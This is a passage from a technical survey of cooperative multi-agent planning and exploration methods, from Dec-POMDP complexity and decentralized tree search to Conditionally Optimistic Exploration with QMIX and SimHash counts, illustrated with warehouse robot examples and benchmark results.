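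Stronger alternatives now exist for games of this kind. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) concludes that learning can now be combined with search even when much of the information is hidden, as long as a fast and accurate simulator is available. A builder who expects an opponent to study the program and adapt should therefore start from a method designed to approach equilibrium. If the uncertainty comes only from chance and limited sensors, as it does for the robot and the crate, no one exploits a predictable choice, and visit counts kept for each history are enough.

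## Planning apart when agents cannot share what they see

A single robot that cannot see the full state can store visit counts for each history of its own actions and observations. When there are two robots, each has its own history, and neither has access to the other's.

In the example of the robots in separate aisles, suppose each aisle is clear 80% of the time, independently of the other. The rewards are still 1 for lifting the crate together, 0.2 for each parcel and nothing for a failed lift. A program that saw both aisles would have the robots lift when both are clear and carry parcels otherwise, earning about 0.78 on average. It could search a tree with one node for each combination of the two robots' histories. Lifting would have the higher visit count at the node "clear, clear", and carrying would have the higher count at "clear, blocked". But the first robot has only seen "clear",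 which fits both nodes, so it can't tell which node's counts to use. On their own, the robots do best by lifting whenever their own aisle is clear, which earns 0.72 on average.

Even with separate counts at each robot's own history, the value of a robot's action still depends on how its partner acts. When the first robot's aisle is clear, lifting is worth 0.84 if the partner lifts whenever it can, and 0.2 if the partner always carries. Each robot therefore needs a belief about what the other has seen and how the other chooses actions based on its observations.

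Conditional counts fail for a similar reason. They record what has worked for the second robot after each choice by the first, but the second robot cannot see that choice. The larger bonus for a leader doesn't help either, since it relies on a follower that sees what the leader did.

### What the complexity result rules out

Planning with a hidden state is harder for a team than for a single agent. For a single agent that cannot see the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which probably means it takes doubly exponential time. For comparison, $2^{10}$ is 1,024, while $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits.

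The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a large square grid when only certain types may lie next to each other. In the team task, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. The team loses 1 if the answers break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if both agents have the same square and name different tiles.

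Any two squares can come up, so the agents avoid every loss only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment reveals the two squares in 40 steps, but each policy must specify a tile for every one of the more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that suit those squares.

The theorem rules out both a polynomial-time algorithm and a quick translation into an ordinary Markov decision process. With three or more agents, it holds even if their combined observations would reveal the full state, so the difficulty can come entirely from the agents not sharing what they observe. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. But planning for a particular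 warehouse may be much easier than solving a tiling puzzle, and a builder may be able to let the robots exchange a few messages or do the planning beforehand.

### Repeating each other's calculations

In the multi-player UCB1 of Chang and colleagues, players share a reward and infer each other's actions by making identical calculations. This is an example of what Kao and colleagues call the common-information approach. With two robots and two actions each, the first robot takes its first action twice and then its second action twice, while the second robot alternates, so they try every pair once in four steps. From then on, each robot calculates the average reward plus bonus for all four pairs and carries out its own part of the pair with the highest total. In simulations with three players and 100,000 rounds, regret grew logarithmically, but it grew linearly when each player ran an ordinary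 UCB rule as if it were alone.

This approach requires very tight coordination. Every agent has to do the calculations for the whole team, know the details of the others' algorithms and, if the algorithms use random numbers, share the seeds. A robot that misses a single reward may start to predict its partner wrongly.

In the aisles, a robot can predict its partner's rule, such as "lift if clear", but not its partner's action, which depends on an observation the robot doesn't have. Each robot has four possible rules, so the pair could run the same method on 16 combinations of rules if both see the team's reward. The three-step task in the background section would have 16,384 combinations to try at least once.

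The method can fail when each robot receives its own noisy copy of the reward, even if the robots can see each other's actions. In the loading bay, the robots should use different doors. Suppose that after they try each pair of actions once, the first robot's readings slightly favour right–left and the second robot's favour left–right. Both robots then go right and use the same door.

The bonus would normally correct an unlucky start like this, but the two good pairs stay at one visit each, so their bonuses stay equal and the first readings decide their ranking forever. After 10,000 steps, the UCB1 bonus is about 4.3 for each good pair and 0.04 for right–right, but the robots still go right together. Each robot keeps trying to explore a pair that they can only carry out together. In this example, they have a one in two chance of getting stuck at one of the doors. Chang and colleagues' proof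 of linear regret relies on the same kind of deadlock.

*Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (2023) addresses this case and aims for logarithmic regret. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025) lets players use side information about the likely rewards. It slightly modifies LinUCB, a single-player rule with the same form of bonus as LinUCT, to handle either unseen actions or separate rewards.

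### Searching with a model of the teammates

An agent can also run its own search and use a model to predict what its teammates will do. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020), in *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, put the predicted actions into the simulator, so the tree branches only on the searching agent's actions. In a team of four robots with five actions each, the search compares five actions at each node instead of 625 joint actions.

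The models come from earlier runs. At first, every robot runs UCT with a simple hand-written guess about the others. The program records which action each robot takes in each state and trains a neural network to imitate that robot. It then gives the new networks to one robot, which plans against them in the next round of simulations. In the following round, another robot gets an update.

In the smallest test, two cleaning robots had ten steps to clear eight pieces of litter. Each robot assumed that the other would take the larger piles, so it went for the single pieces itself. Together they cleared about 5.5 pieces on average. Once the second robot had learned how the first one behaved, they cleared about 7.9. Four robots also improved on a larger map. Czechowski and Oliehoek deliberately chose layouts where the hand-written assumptions would do badly, and they expected little improvement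 in more typical ones. When new litter kept appearing at random, performance sometimes got worse after the third round, which they attributed to networks that imitated the robots imperfectly.

If the robots have perfect models of each other, search long enough, and change their policies one at a time, the team's expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and the policies end in a Nash equilibrium. This is not guaranteed if they change at the same time. Suppose that in the aisles the first robot lifts whenever it can and the second always carries, so the team earns 0.24 on average. If both respond to each other at once, the first switches to carrying and the second to lifting. In the next round they switch back, and the team keeps earning 0.24 on average.

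If only the second robot changes, both robots lift whenever they can and the team earns 0.72. If only the first changes, both carry parcels and the team earns 0.4. Either result is a Nash equilibrium, so neither robot can increase the team's earnings by changing alone.

Czechowski and Oliehoek's robots all see the full state, so the robot running the tree search can use a network to predict a teammate's action from what it sees itself. When robots are in separate aisles and can't share what they see, the teammate acts on a history that the searching robot doesn't know. Czechowski and Oliehoek leave that case to future work.

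### Improving one policy at a time

*Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) solves this by giving each agent a finite-state controller, a small machine in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. Two nodes could be enough for a robot in an aisle: "lift" after seeing a clear aisle and "carry" after seeing a blocked one. If the partner's controller is fixed, the first robot can treat the partner's current node as part of the hidden state, and only has to estimate that node rather than consider every history the partner might have.

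The first robot then has an ordinary single-agent problem, so POMCP can solve it with visit counts at the robot's own histories. The method, MC-JESP, turns the answers into a new controller as follows:

1. POMCP chooses an action for the robot's initial belief, and this becomes the first node.
2. The program simulates that action and collects a new belief for each observation that can follow.
3. If an existing node has nearly the same belief, the program links to it. Otherwise it runs POMCP again and adds a node, up to a limit of 10, 30 or 50.
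4. When no nodes are left to expand, the program estimates the team's reward with a million simulations. It keeps the new controller only if the reward has gone up.

The agents take turns planning until none can improve the result alone. They finish planning before the task begins, and during the task each agent needs only its own controller and observations.

You et al. ran the method 20 times on each of five standard two-agent problems, with one second per POMCP decision. On box pushing, the average run scored 220.9 and the best 223.8, compared with 224.4 for a near-optimal solver that has the full list of probabilities. But on Dec-Tiger, the average run scored −2.3 and the best 13.4. In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and do best if they open the other door together. An agent whose partner opens doors at the wrong times has little to gain by changing alone.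 In the same way, two robots in the aisles that always carry parcels will never start to lift.

Restarting helps, but the 20 runs on Dec-Tiger took about an hour and a half. You et al. also start from controllers designed as if the agents could share their observations, because random starts often led to poor results. Longer POMCP searches raised the average on Dec-Tiger but made unusually good runs rarer. A more accurate best response can lead more reliably to the same mediocre equilibrium.

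### Choosing the rules in order before the task

A central planner can avoid the trap if it considers how the second robot would respond to each rule for the first. Peralez and colleagues have the planner choose one agent's decision rule at a time, where a decision rule gives an action for each of that agent's local histories at a certain step. For two agents with rules $d_1$ and $d_2$,

$$V(s) = \max_{d_1}\max_{d_2} Q(s, d_1, d_2).$$

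Here $s$ is a probability distribution over the hidden states and both agents' histories, not the state of the warehouse. The planner can calculate it from the model and the rules it has chosen so far, without observing anything. The planner therefore has the common node that the robots lack during the task. If it gives the first robot the rule "lift if clear", the best reply for the second is the same rule, and the team earns 0.72. If it gives the first robot "always carry", the best possible result is 0.4, so it chooses "lift if clear".

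In the earlier tree over agents, the second robot's action depended on the first robot's action. Here, only the choice of the second robot's rule depends on the first robot's rule. Both rules are fixed before the task starts, so the robots can follow them at the same time without seeing or hearing each other.

Choosing in order also takes much less computation. In the five-step task from the background section, each robot has 16 possible observation histories at the last step, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ decision rules per robot and about 4.3 billion pairs. Peralez and colleagues estimate the future reward with functions that add up a separate contribution from each history. With one such function, a planner choosing for one robot can pick the better of two actions for each history separately, which takes 32 evaluations. It cannot do this for both robots at once, because the best action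 for one depends on the other's whole rule.

This is consistent with the complexity result. The work at each step is polynomial in the size of the distribution $s$, but the number of histories in $s$ can grow exponentially with time. The planner also needs all the model's probabilities, not just a simulator.

The experiments gave each method one hour on one processor core and reported the best of three runs. On box pushing with 100 steps, the sequential planner scored 2,366, while the joint version, which chose all agents' rules together, scored 1,895. With seven recycling robots, the joint version ran out of time even on a two-step task. The sequential planner scored 185.5 over ten steps, about twice as much as two methods in which the agents learned separately.

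The equation guarantees the best plan only if the planner knows the value of every reply. The program in these experiments keeps a single estimate per decision, so it can still get stuck. To escape, it sometimes takes random or hand-designed steps or accepts a worse plan. Its guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited running time, but an hour may be too short. With five agents on the tiger problem, it scored 3.84 over four steps and −5.43 over eight. Peralez and colleagues don't use visit counts here. A plain UCT search over decision rules would have 65,536 untried options for each robot at the fifth step.

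### Sending suggestions instead of observations

Agents that can exchange short messages during the task can recover much of what they lose by seeing different things. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024), each agent sends only the joint action it would choose if it controlled the whole team. In the aisle example, a robot with a clear aisle suggests that both lift, because this works 80% of the time, and a robot with a blocked aisle suggests that both carry. Each robot can infer what the other saw from its suggestion, so the team can earn the full 0.78.

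In longer tasks, the receiver keeps a list of beliefs that the sender might hold. After each step, it extends the list to cover every observation the sender could have made. When a suggestion arrives, it deletes the beliefs under which the sender would have suggested something else. It then combines a remaining belief with its own by multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them. It uses the result to look up an action in a policy for the whole team. In the published version, one agent does this and announces the final joint action to the others.

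The table shows average scores from 2,000 simulations with two agents. The no-communication column lists the best results from earlier work, where available.

| Problem | All observations shared | Suggestions only | Messages ignored | No communication, best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | −68.1 | 13.5 |
| Box pushing | 222.9 | 223.0 | 163.6 | 224.4 |
| Box pushing, unreliable observations | 204.3 | 199.8 | 138.5 | – |
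| Mars Rover | 29.0 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| Mars Rover, unknown start | 23.9 | 19.8 | 15.3 | – |

Suggestions work less well when different beliefs lead to the same suggestion. If each aisle were clear only 30% of the time, a robot would suggest carrying parcels whatever it saw, so its messages would contain no information. The robots would then carry parcels even when both aisles were clear. In the box-pushing task with unreliable observations, the list of possible beliefs reached its limit of 200 in 88% of the runs. On Mars Rover with an unknown start, the lists stayed very short, but the receiver still often picked the wrong belief. When the agents sent a message that identified a smaller set of beliefs, the score rose from 19.8 to 23.9.

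The method assumes that messages always arrive, carry no penalty and come from agents whose policies the receiver knows. A team that meets these strong assumptions could often just send the observations. In Dec-Tiger, an agent has two possible observations but nine joint actions to suggest, so a suggestion takes more bits than the observation. Suggestions make more sense when the observations are large, such as camera images, or when a teammate is a person. Preparing the policies also takes a lot of computation in larger teams, because each policy covers the joint actions of all agents.

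### A local problem for each agent

When there are dozens of robots, each can plan for its own surroundings and ignore the rest. *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to robots that must keep reaching new destinations without colliding. Each robot knows the fixed obstacles on the whole map but sees other robots and their current destinations only within an 11 by 11 area around itself.

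At every step, the robot builds a small planning problem from what it sees and treats all other free cells as empty. It then searches with PUCT. The tree includes every possible move of the robot itself and its two nearest neighbours, up to 125 combinations. For robots further away, it includes only the move that a neural network considers most likely. After 250 expansions, the robot takes its own part of the most visited joint action, throws the tree away and starts again with its next observation. (The published formula for updating the average reward adds the visit count to the old average where it should multiply them, so anyone implementing the method should correct this.)

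The robots reached more destinations per step than those using SCRIMP, a learned method in which nearby robots communicate. They reached about 16% more on random maps and in a warehouse, and 46% more in mazes. With the search, they reached roughly twice as many destinations as with the network alone. With 192 robots, each decision took about 300 milliseconds, compared with 107 for SCRIMP.

Each robot plans its neighbours' moves as well as its own, but the neighbours don't receive that plan. They build their own trees, often with different robots in view. Two robots may meet in a corridor, each expecting the other to back out. Skrynnik and colleagues saw many robots block each other in this way on maps where a narrow passage joined two halves. Planning for the neighbours still helped, and when a robot planned only its own moves, the results got worse as the warehouse filled up. Doubling the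 number of expansions improved results only slightly.

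## Adding the bonus during training only: Conditionally Optimistic Exploration

An agent that plans during the task needs a model of its teammates or a way to communicate with them. Conditionally Optimistic Exploration (COE), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither because it uses centralized training with decentralized execution. Conditional counts influence which actions the agents try during training. After training, each agent uses a neural network to choose actions based on its own local history, without the counts or any search.

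### One value for the team and one for each agent

COE uses Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value $Q$ of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect after taking that action. The program repeatedly moves this estimate towards a target, which is the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target contains an estimate. In large problems, a neural network produces the estimates, and the program trains it on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps.

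A team could learn in two simple ways. Each agent could learn its own values from the team's reward, but most of what it sees is then the effect of other agents' actions. Or one network could learn a value for every joint action, which is impractical for a large team and gives no agent a rule it can follow alone. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) found both approaches unsatisfactory and proposed a sum instead:

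$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s local history. The program trains the sum to predict the team's total reward, which trains all the parts at once. The best joint action then consists of each agent's own best action, so the program can find it without comparing every joint action, and each agent can find its own part without seeing anyone else's values.

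QMIX keeps this property without limiting the team's value to a sum of the agents' values. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the agents' values with a mixing network whose weights are never negative, so the team's value cannot fall when one agent's value rises. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the state can affect the team's value in any way. The agents don't need the mixing network after training.

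The difference matters in a small game where two agents each choose A or B. The team gets a reward of 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. In one test, the first agent could choose between this game and another that always gave a reward of 7. The sum put the best outcome of the A-or-B game at 6.51, so the team took the 7. QMIX correctly estimated that outcome at 8.

QMIX cannot exactly fit the rewards in the example of the two robots and the crate, because lifting is better than carrying when the partner lifts and worse when the partner carries. If QMIX ranks lifting above carrying, it has to give two parcels (0.4) and a failed lift (0.2) the same value. If it ranks carrying higher, it has to give a successful lift (1) and a failed one the same value. The ranking with the smaller average error depends on how often the robots try lifting. If each robot independently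 lifts more than about 10% of the time, the best fit ranks lifting first. At 5% each, the robots lift the crate together once in 400 steps on average, and the best fit ranks carrying first.

So exploration has to produce good joint actions often enough, not just once. More random exploration doesn't always help, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues cite work by Mahajan and colleagues in which it made QMIX's limitation worse. Danino and Shimkin's *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) still lists exploration of large joint action spaces among the reasons teams need so many more training steps than single agents.

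### The procedure

COE can use any value decomposition, and Zhao and colleagues use QMIX. At each training step:

1. The agents choose in a fixed order. Agent $i$ takes the action $a$ with the highest
$$Q_i(\tau_i, a) + c_{\text{act}}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(s, a_{<i})}{N(s, a_{<i}, a)}},$$
where $s$ is the full state and $a_{<i}$ stands for the actions of the preceding agents.
2. All agents carry out their actions at once. The simulator returns a reward and the next state.
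3. The program adds 1 to the count of this state and joint action, and stores the step in the replay buffer.
4. The program draws past steps from the buffer and trains the networks towards a target that contains two more bonuses.

If $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action and a prime marks the next step, the target is

$$y = r + \frac{c_{\text{rew}}}{\sqrt{N(s,\mathbf{a})}} + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} \text{Mix}\left(\left[Q_i(\tau'_i, a'_i) + \frac{c_{\text{boot}}}{\sqrt{N(s', a'_{<i}, a'_i)}}\right]_{i=1}^{n}\right).$$

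After training, the program drops all three bonuses, and each agent takes the action with the highest $Q_i$.

### Why there are three bonuses

The idea of adding bonuses in three places comes from OPIQ, a single-agent method that Rashid, Peng and colleagues developed in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020). OPIQ addresses the problem that a new neural network usually predicts values near zero, so if all rewards are positive, an untried action looks worse than almost anything the agent has tried.

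Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.1 and another gives 1, and the agent's value estimates for both start at 0. If the agent tries the first action, its value rises above 0, and the agent never tries the other. Adding a bonus to the reward makes this worse, because it raises only the value of the action already taken. Starting all the values high helps only briefly, because training on some actions also changes the network's predictions for the rest. The bonus in the acting rule solves this problem because it depends on the visit counts, not on the network.

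The acting bonus shrinks as soon as a count rises, so the agents could stop exploring an action before the neural network, which learns slowly, has learned much from it. The reward bonus becomes part of the learned value, so it fades more slowly. The bonus in the bootstrapped part of the target raises the value of actions that lead to states where the team has not yet tried everything. This gives an agent a reason to return to such a state even if that takes several steps. It also carries the uncertainty about later agents' choices back to earlier steps.

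Rashid, Peng and colleagues tested their three bonuses on a maze with a single reward at the end. With only the reward bonus, the agent did not find the goal. It did when they added the acting bonus, and the third bonus made the results more stable. Removing the reward bonus also made the results worse, which surprised them because in theory it should be needed only when outcomes are random. The maze had one agent and a visible state, so the results support the reasons for the three bonuses but do not test conditioning them on teammates' actions.

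In COE, the third bonus also makes the target harder to calculate. Each agent's bonus depends on what the preceding agents choose, so the best joint action may not consist of each agent's separate best choice. Finding the exact maximum for eight agents with three actions each requires comparing all 6,561 joint actions for every sampled step. Letting the agents choose in order again is a faster approximation, but it can miss a joint action whose bonus comes mainly from a later agent.

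### How much the acting bonus can change

Suppose $c_{\text{act}} = 0.01$, the preceding choices have come up 100 times in this state, and the agent has then taken a particular action 4 times. The bonus is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{4}} \approx 0.015.$$

An action with 50 of the 100 visits has a bonus of about 0.004. The rarer action is therefore chosen only if its value is at most about 0.011 lower, so the bonus changes the choice only when the values are nearly equal. To overcome a gap of 0.2 with these counts, $c_{\text{act}}$ would have to be about 0.18. The bonus also grows slowly with parent visits. After a million parent visits and a single visit to the action, it is still only about 0.05.

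The two training bonuses can have more influence with the same constant because they add up over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 0.001 at every step adds up to 0.1 over a long task. A reward bonus with $c_{\text{rew}} = 0.01$ is 0.001 per step when each joint action along the way has 100 visits. Only differences in the accumulated bonus between actions affect the choice, but these can easily exceed 0.015.

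As in UCT, an action with no visits needs a separate rule. If that rule gives the action an infinite score, the agent tries it regardless of the constant. In a state the team has never met, all eight agents choose arbitrarily. All eight can choose by value in the same step only after at least 17 visits to the state, because each agent must first have tried its two other actions after the preceding agents' preferred choices.

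Another option is to add 1 to the counts, as OPIQ does to keep its bonuses finite. With 100 parent visits and $c_{\text{act}} = 0.01$, an untried action then gets a bonus of about 0.03, and the agents may never try it if its estimated value is 0.1 too low. The bonus in the training target must be finite, because an infinite target would ruin the network.

### Departures from UCT

In UCT on the tree over agents, both the average reward and the count at a node depend on the preceding agents' actions, whereas in COE only the count does. The second robot at the loading bay can track how often it has gone right after the first robot went left, but it has a single value for going right, whatever the first robot does. It needs a single value because the robots won't see each other's choices after training, so they have to learn a fixed arrangement, such as the first robot always going left and the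 second always going right.

For that, the robots need some way to differ. If they share one network and make the same observations, they compute the same values and mirror each other again once the counts are gone. When agents share a network, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues add each agent's identification number to the input, so the network can compute different values for different agents.

The counts also use the full state, but the values do not. In the example with separate aisles, the first robot may lift during training when both aisles are clear, because the program has rarely recorded a lift in that state, and carry when only its own aisle is clear. After training, it cannot tell these situations apart. The network therefore learns partly from behaviour that the agents cannot reproduce after training. This matters less as the acting bonus shrinks.

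UCT repeatedly restarts its simulator from the same state, while COE moves forward through each training episode and returns to a state only when the agents happen to reach it again. COE keeps its counts for the whole of training, whereas a UCT program usually rebuilds most of its counts for each decision. UCT's averages change as soon as a run ends, but COE's networks may need many updates to reflect the same result.

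In UCT, the averages are in units of reward, so the range of rewards gives a starting point for the bonus constant. QMIX's individual values have no fixed unit. If they were all ten times smaller and the mixing network multiplied them by ten, the team's value would not change, but the same $c_{\text{act}}$ would have ten times the effect on the agents' choices. The effect of $c_{\text{boot}}$ also depends on how strongly the mixing network weights each agent.

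UCT's guarantee does not carry over to COE. Zhao and colleagues cite Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof of logarithmic regret, but that proof has the gap that Shah and colleagues found. Even a complete proof would not cover COE's neural networks, hidden states or values that ignore the preceding agents. For a version of OPIQ that stores its values in a table, Rashid, Peng and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, but only for a single agent that sees the full state. For bonuses inversely proportional to the square root of the count, like COE's, their bound also grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. In a team, the number of actions would be the number of joint actions.

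### Counting states that never repeat

A state in a simulated warehouse may include the exact position of every robot and parcel, so it almost never occurs twice, and plain counts stay at zero for nearly every state (Martin, Narayanan S. et al., 2017, *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*). COE therefore groups similar states with SimHash, which *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft et al., 2016) used to count states in video games.

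The program describes a state by a list of $D$ numbers, $g(s)$. Before training, it draws a matrix $A$ with $k$ rows and $D$ columns of random numbers from a normal distribution, which it never changes. The code of a state is

$$\phi(s) = \text{sign}(A\,g(s)),$$

a string of $k$ plus or minus signs, or bits. Each row of $A$ defines a random plane through the origin, and each bit records on which side of a plane the state lies. States with the same code share their counts.

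Two states whose lists point in similar directions usually agree on most bits. If the angle between them is 9 degrees, each bit agrees with probability 0.95. The two states then have the same code 66% of the time with 8 bits, 44% with 16 bits, and about twice in a million with 256 bits. Only the direction matters, so doubling every number leaves the code unchanged. A builder should therefore center the numbers around zero and put them on similar scales before computing the code. Otherwise a robot at position (1, 2) and one at (2, 4) may count as in the same place.

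*CDE* (2025) still uses the method, applying it to language models. It hashes the network's internal description of a prompt and response, and gives a bonus to unusual ones. Martin and colleagues suggest counting individual features of a state instead of whole hash codes. An unvisited state then gets a higher count if it shares features with familiar ones, and the computation grows with the number of features instead of the number of states.

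### Adding up joint counts

COE gets its conditional counts by adding up the counts of complete joint actions. Suppose two robots at the loading bay have been in the same group of states 20 times:

| First robot | Second robot goes left | Second robot goes right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The first robot uses the total visit counts, 16 and 4. If the first robot goes right, the second robot uses 3 and 1, with a parent count of 4. Before multiplying by $c_{\text{act}}$, the first robot's bonuses are about 0.61 for left and 1.22 for right, and the second robot's are about 0.96 and 1.67 in this case.

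With eight agents and three actions each, the sums for the first agent cover 6,561 entries. The program can avoid this work by keeping a separate count for every prefix (the actions of the first agent, of the first two agents, and so on). Each step then updates nine counts, including the total for the state. The disadvantage is that the order of the agents can't change later, whereas joint counts can supply the sums for any order.

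### How many counts the team can fill

SimHash with 8 bits has 256 possible codes, and with 16 bits it has 65,536. Each code needs a count for every joint action. The table shows the average number of visits per count over four million training steps, about the length of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

| Team | Joint actions | Counts with 8 bits | Average visits | Counts with 16 bits | Average visits |
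|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 actions | 216 | 55,296 | 72 | 14.2 million | 0.28 |
| 4 agents, 6 actions | 1,296 | 331,776 | 12 | 84.9 million | 0.05 |
| 8 agents, 3 actions | 6,561 | 1.7 million | 2.4 | 430 million | 0.01 |

In practice, visits concentrate on some states and actions, so those have higher counts. Still, with 16 bits and eight agents, at least 99% of the joint counts stay at zero.

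The early agents have much better evidence because their counts combine many joint actions. With 8 bits and visits spread evenly, the first of eight agents has about 5,200 visits per action and a bonus of 0.06, before multiplying by $c_{\text{act}}$. The fourth has about 190 visits and a bonus of 0.26, and the last has 2.4 visits and a bonus of 1.29. The last agent therefore explores far more than the first, although earlier agents should have larger bonuses according to Kao and colleagues' theory.

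### Choosing the settings

Zhao and colleagues allow any fixed order, but the sizes of the bonuses suggest that it matters who goes first, since that agent settles early. Researchers can check this by recording how often the bonus changes each agent's choice. If it changes the last agent's choice on many steps but almost never the first agent's, the team is exploring responses to the first agent's action but rarely explores alternatives to that action. A larger constant for early agents or a different order may then help.

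Tang, Houthooft and colleagues' results on two Atari games give some guidance on the hash size. They counted states without actions and lowered the bonus constant as they added bits.

| Bits | Frostbite score | Venture score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 1,117 | 306 |

With 16 bits, the program merged states that called for different behaviour. In Frostbite with 512 bits, it distinguished states by trivial details of the image, so every state looked new. Counting actions as well gave no significant advantage, possibly because a single agent's policy is random enough to try most actions in a new state. Agents are much less likely to try most of the actions when there are thousands of joint actions, but counting joint actions leaves room for far fewer bits.

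A builder can use the counts to check the hash size. If most states still have a count of zero late in training, the hash is too fine, and the agents act almost at random because untried actions have infinite scores. If every code has thousands of visits early on, while the team has seen only part of the warehouse, the hash is too coarse, and new areas get no bonus.

The choice of features can matter more than the number of bits. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues hand-wrote a hash function that used the player's position, the room and a few other facts. The average score was 5,661, but it was only 1,672 when the function also included the positions of enemies. The moving enemies kept producing new states, so the agent earned bonuses by watching them from a distance instead of exploring other rooms. In a warehouse, a conveyor belt that never stops could have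 the same effect.

The constants have to match the task's rewards. *VDSC* (2024) warns that bonuses in the reward can distort what the agent learns about the task, and that their scale needs tuning. In one set of Frostbite runs with 256 bits, the score was 397 without a bonus, 2,583 with a constant of 0.01, 7,849 with 0.2, and 374 with 1.6. If the reward including bonuses rises during training but the team does badly in tests without them, $c_{\text{rew}}$ or $c_{\text{boot}}$ is probably too large. If the acting bonus almost never changes a choice, $c_{\text{act}}$ is too small for the values the network has learned.

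The networks keep what they have learned from the bonuses even after the bonuses are removed at the end. If some joint actions still have low counts, their values may be too high, and the agents may prefer them during the real task. Continuing training for a while with all three constants set to zero may correct this. The program should also recalculate the bonuses whenever it draws a step from the replay buffer, as OPIQ does. If it stored the bonus from a first visit, that bonus would be 100 times too large once the count had reached 10,000.

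Memory use depends on how the program stores the counts. At four bytes per count, a full array for eight agents takes about 1.7 gigabytes with 16 bits and 7 megabytes with 8 bits. A dictionary that holds only the joint actions that have occurred adds at most one entry per step, so four million steps produce at most four million entries, regardless of team size.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues usually used a count-min sketch, which has a fixed size and took less than half the computation of a dictionary. It counts each item in several arrays, at positions given by the remainders when the item's code is divided by different prime numbers, and reports the lowest of those counts. Different items can share a position, so the reported count is sometimes too high but never too low. With six arrays of a million positions each and four million different items, their formula gives a 90% chance that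 an untried item has a count above zero. The chance falls to about 0.02% with 15 million positions per array. A sketch that is too small reports untried joint actions as already tried, so the team stops exploring early even though the recorded counts look normal.

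## Judging whether the bonus helped

COE combines three bonuses with a hash function and a mixing network, so we can't tell from a good overall score which part was responsible. Zhao and colleagues compared COE with three other methods and with four altered versions of COE. Their appendix lists the settings they chose for each, and these settings affect how we should interpret several of the comparisons.

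### Nine tasks

Four of the nine tasks come from Level-Based Foraging, in which agents on a grid collect food. Every agent and every piece of food has a level, and a group can pick up a piece only if its members' levels add up to at least the food's level. The task 15x15-4p-3f has a 15 by 15 grid, four players and three pieces of food, and a team that collects everything scores 1. Three more are particle tasks, in which agents move around a plane. In two, Sparse Tag and Sparse Spread, the agents receive a positive reward only when they complete the task together. The last two are StarCraft battles from SMAC, one easy (2s-vs-1sc) and one hard (3s-vs-5z).

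The other methods were EMC, MAVEN, and QMIX with ordinary random exploration. EMC (2021) adds a reward for curiosity. MAVEN (2019) gives the team a shared hidden variable so its members can commit to a joint strategy for some time. Each method trained for four million steps with five random seeds. Every 100,000 steps, the program tested the team on 100 episodes, making 41 tests in all.

COE's average return on 15x15-4p-3f was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for EMC. On Sparse Spread it was 0.79, compared with 0.41 for a baseline. These averages cover all 41 tests, including the ones at the start of training, so they measure how quickly a team learned as well as how well it played. A team that scored 0 for the first 2.3 million steps and 0.93 from then on would also average about 0.41.

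The supplement by Zhao and colleagues also gives the highest score each method reached at any one test, averaged over the five seeds. The table shows these scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | COE | QMIX | MAVEN | EMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 22.7 ± 0.8 | 22.7 ± 1.6 | 23.5 ± 1.5 | 22.0 ± 2.1 |
| Sparse Tag | 1.60 ± 0.41 | 1.16 ± 0.29 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 1.23 ± 0.35 |
| Sparse Spread | 2.11 ± 1.86 | 1.46 ± 0.28 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 1.31 ± 0.92 |
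| Foraging 10x10-3p-3f | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
| Foraging 15x15-3p-5f | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-3f | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-5f | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
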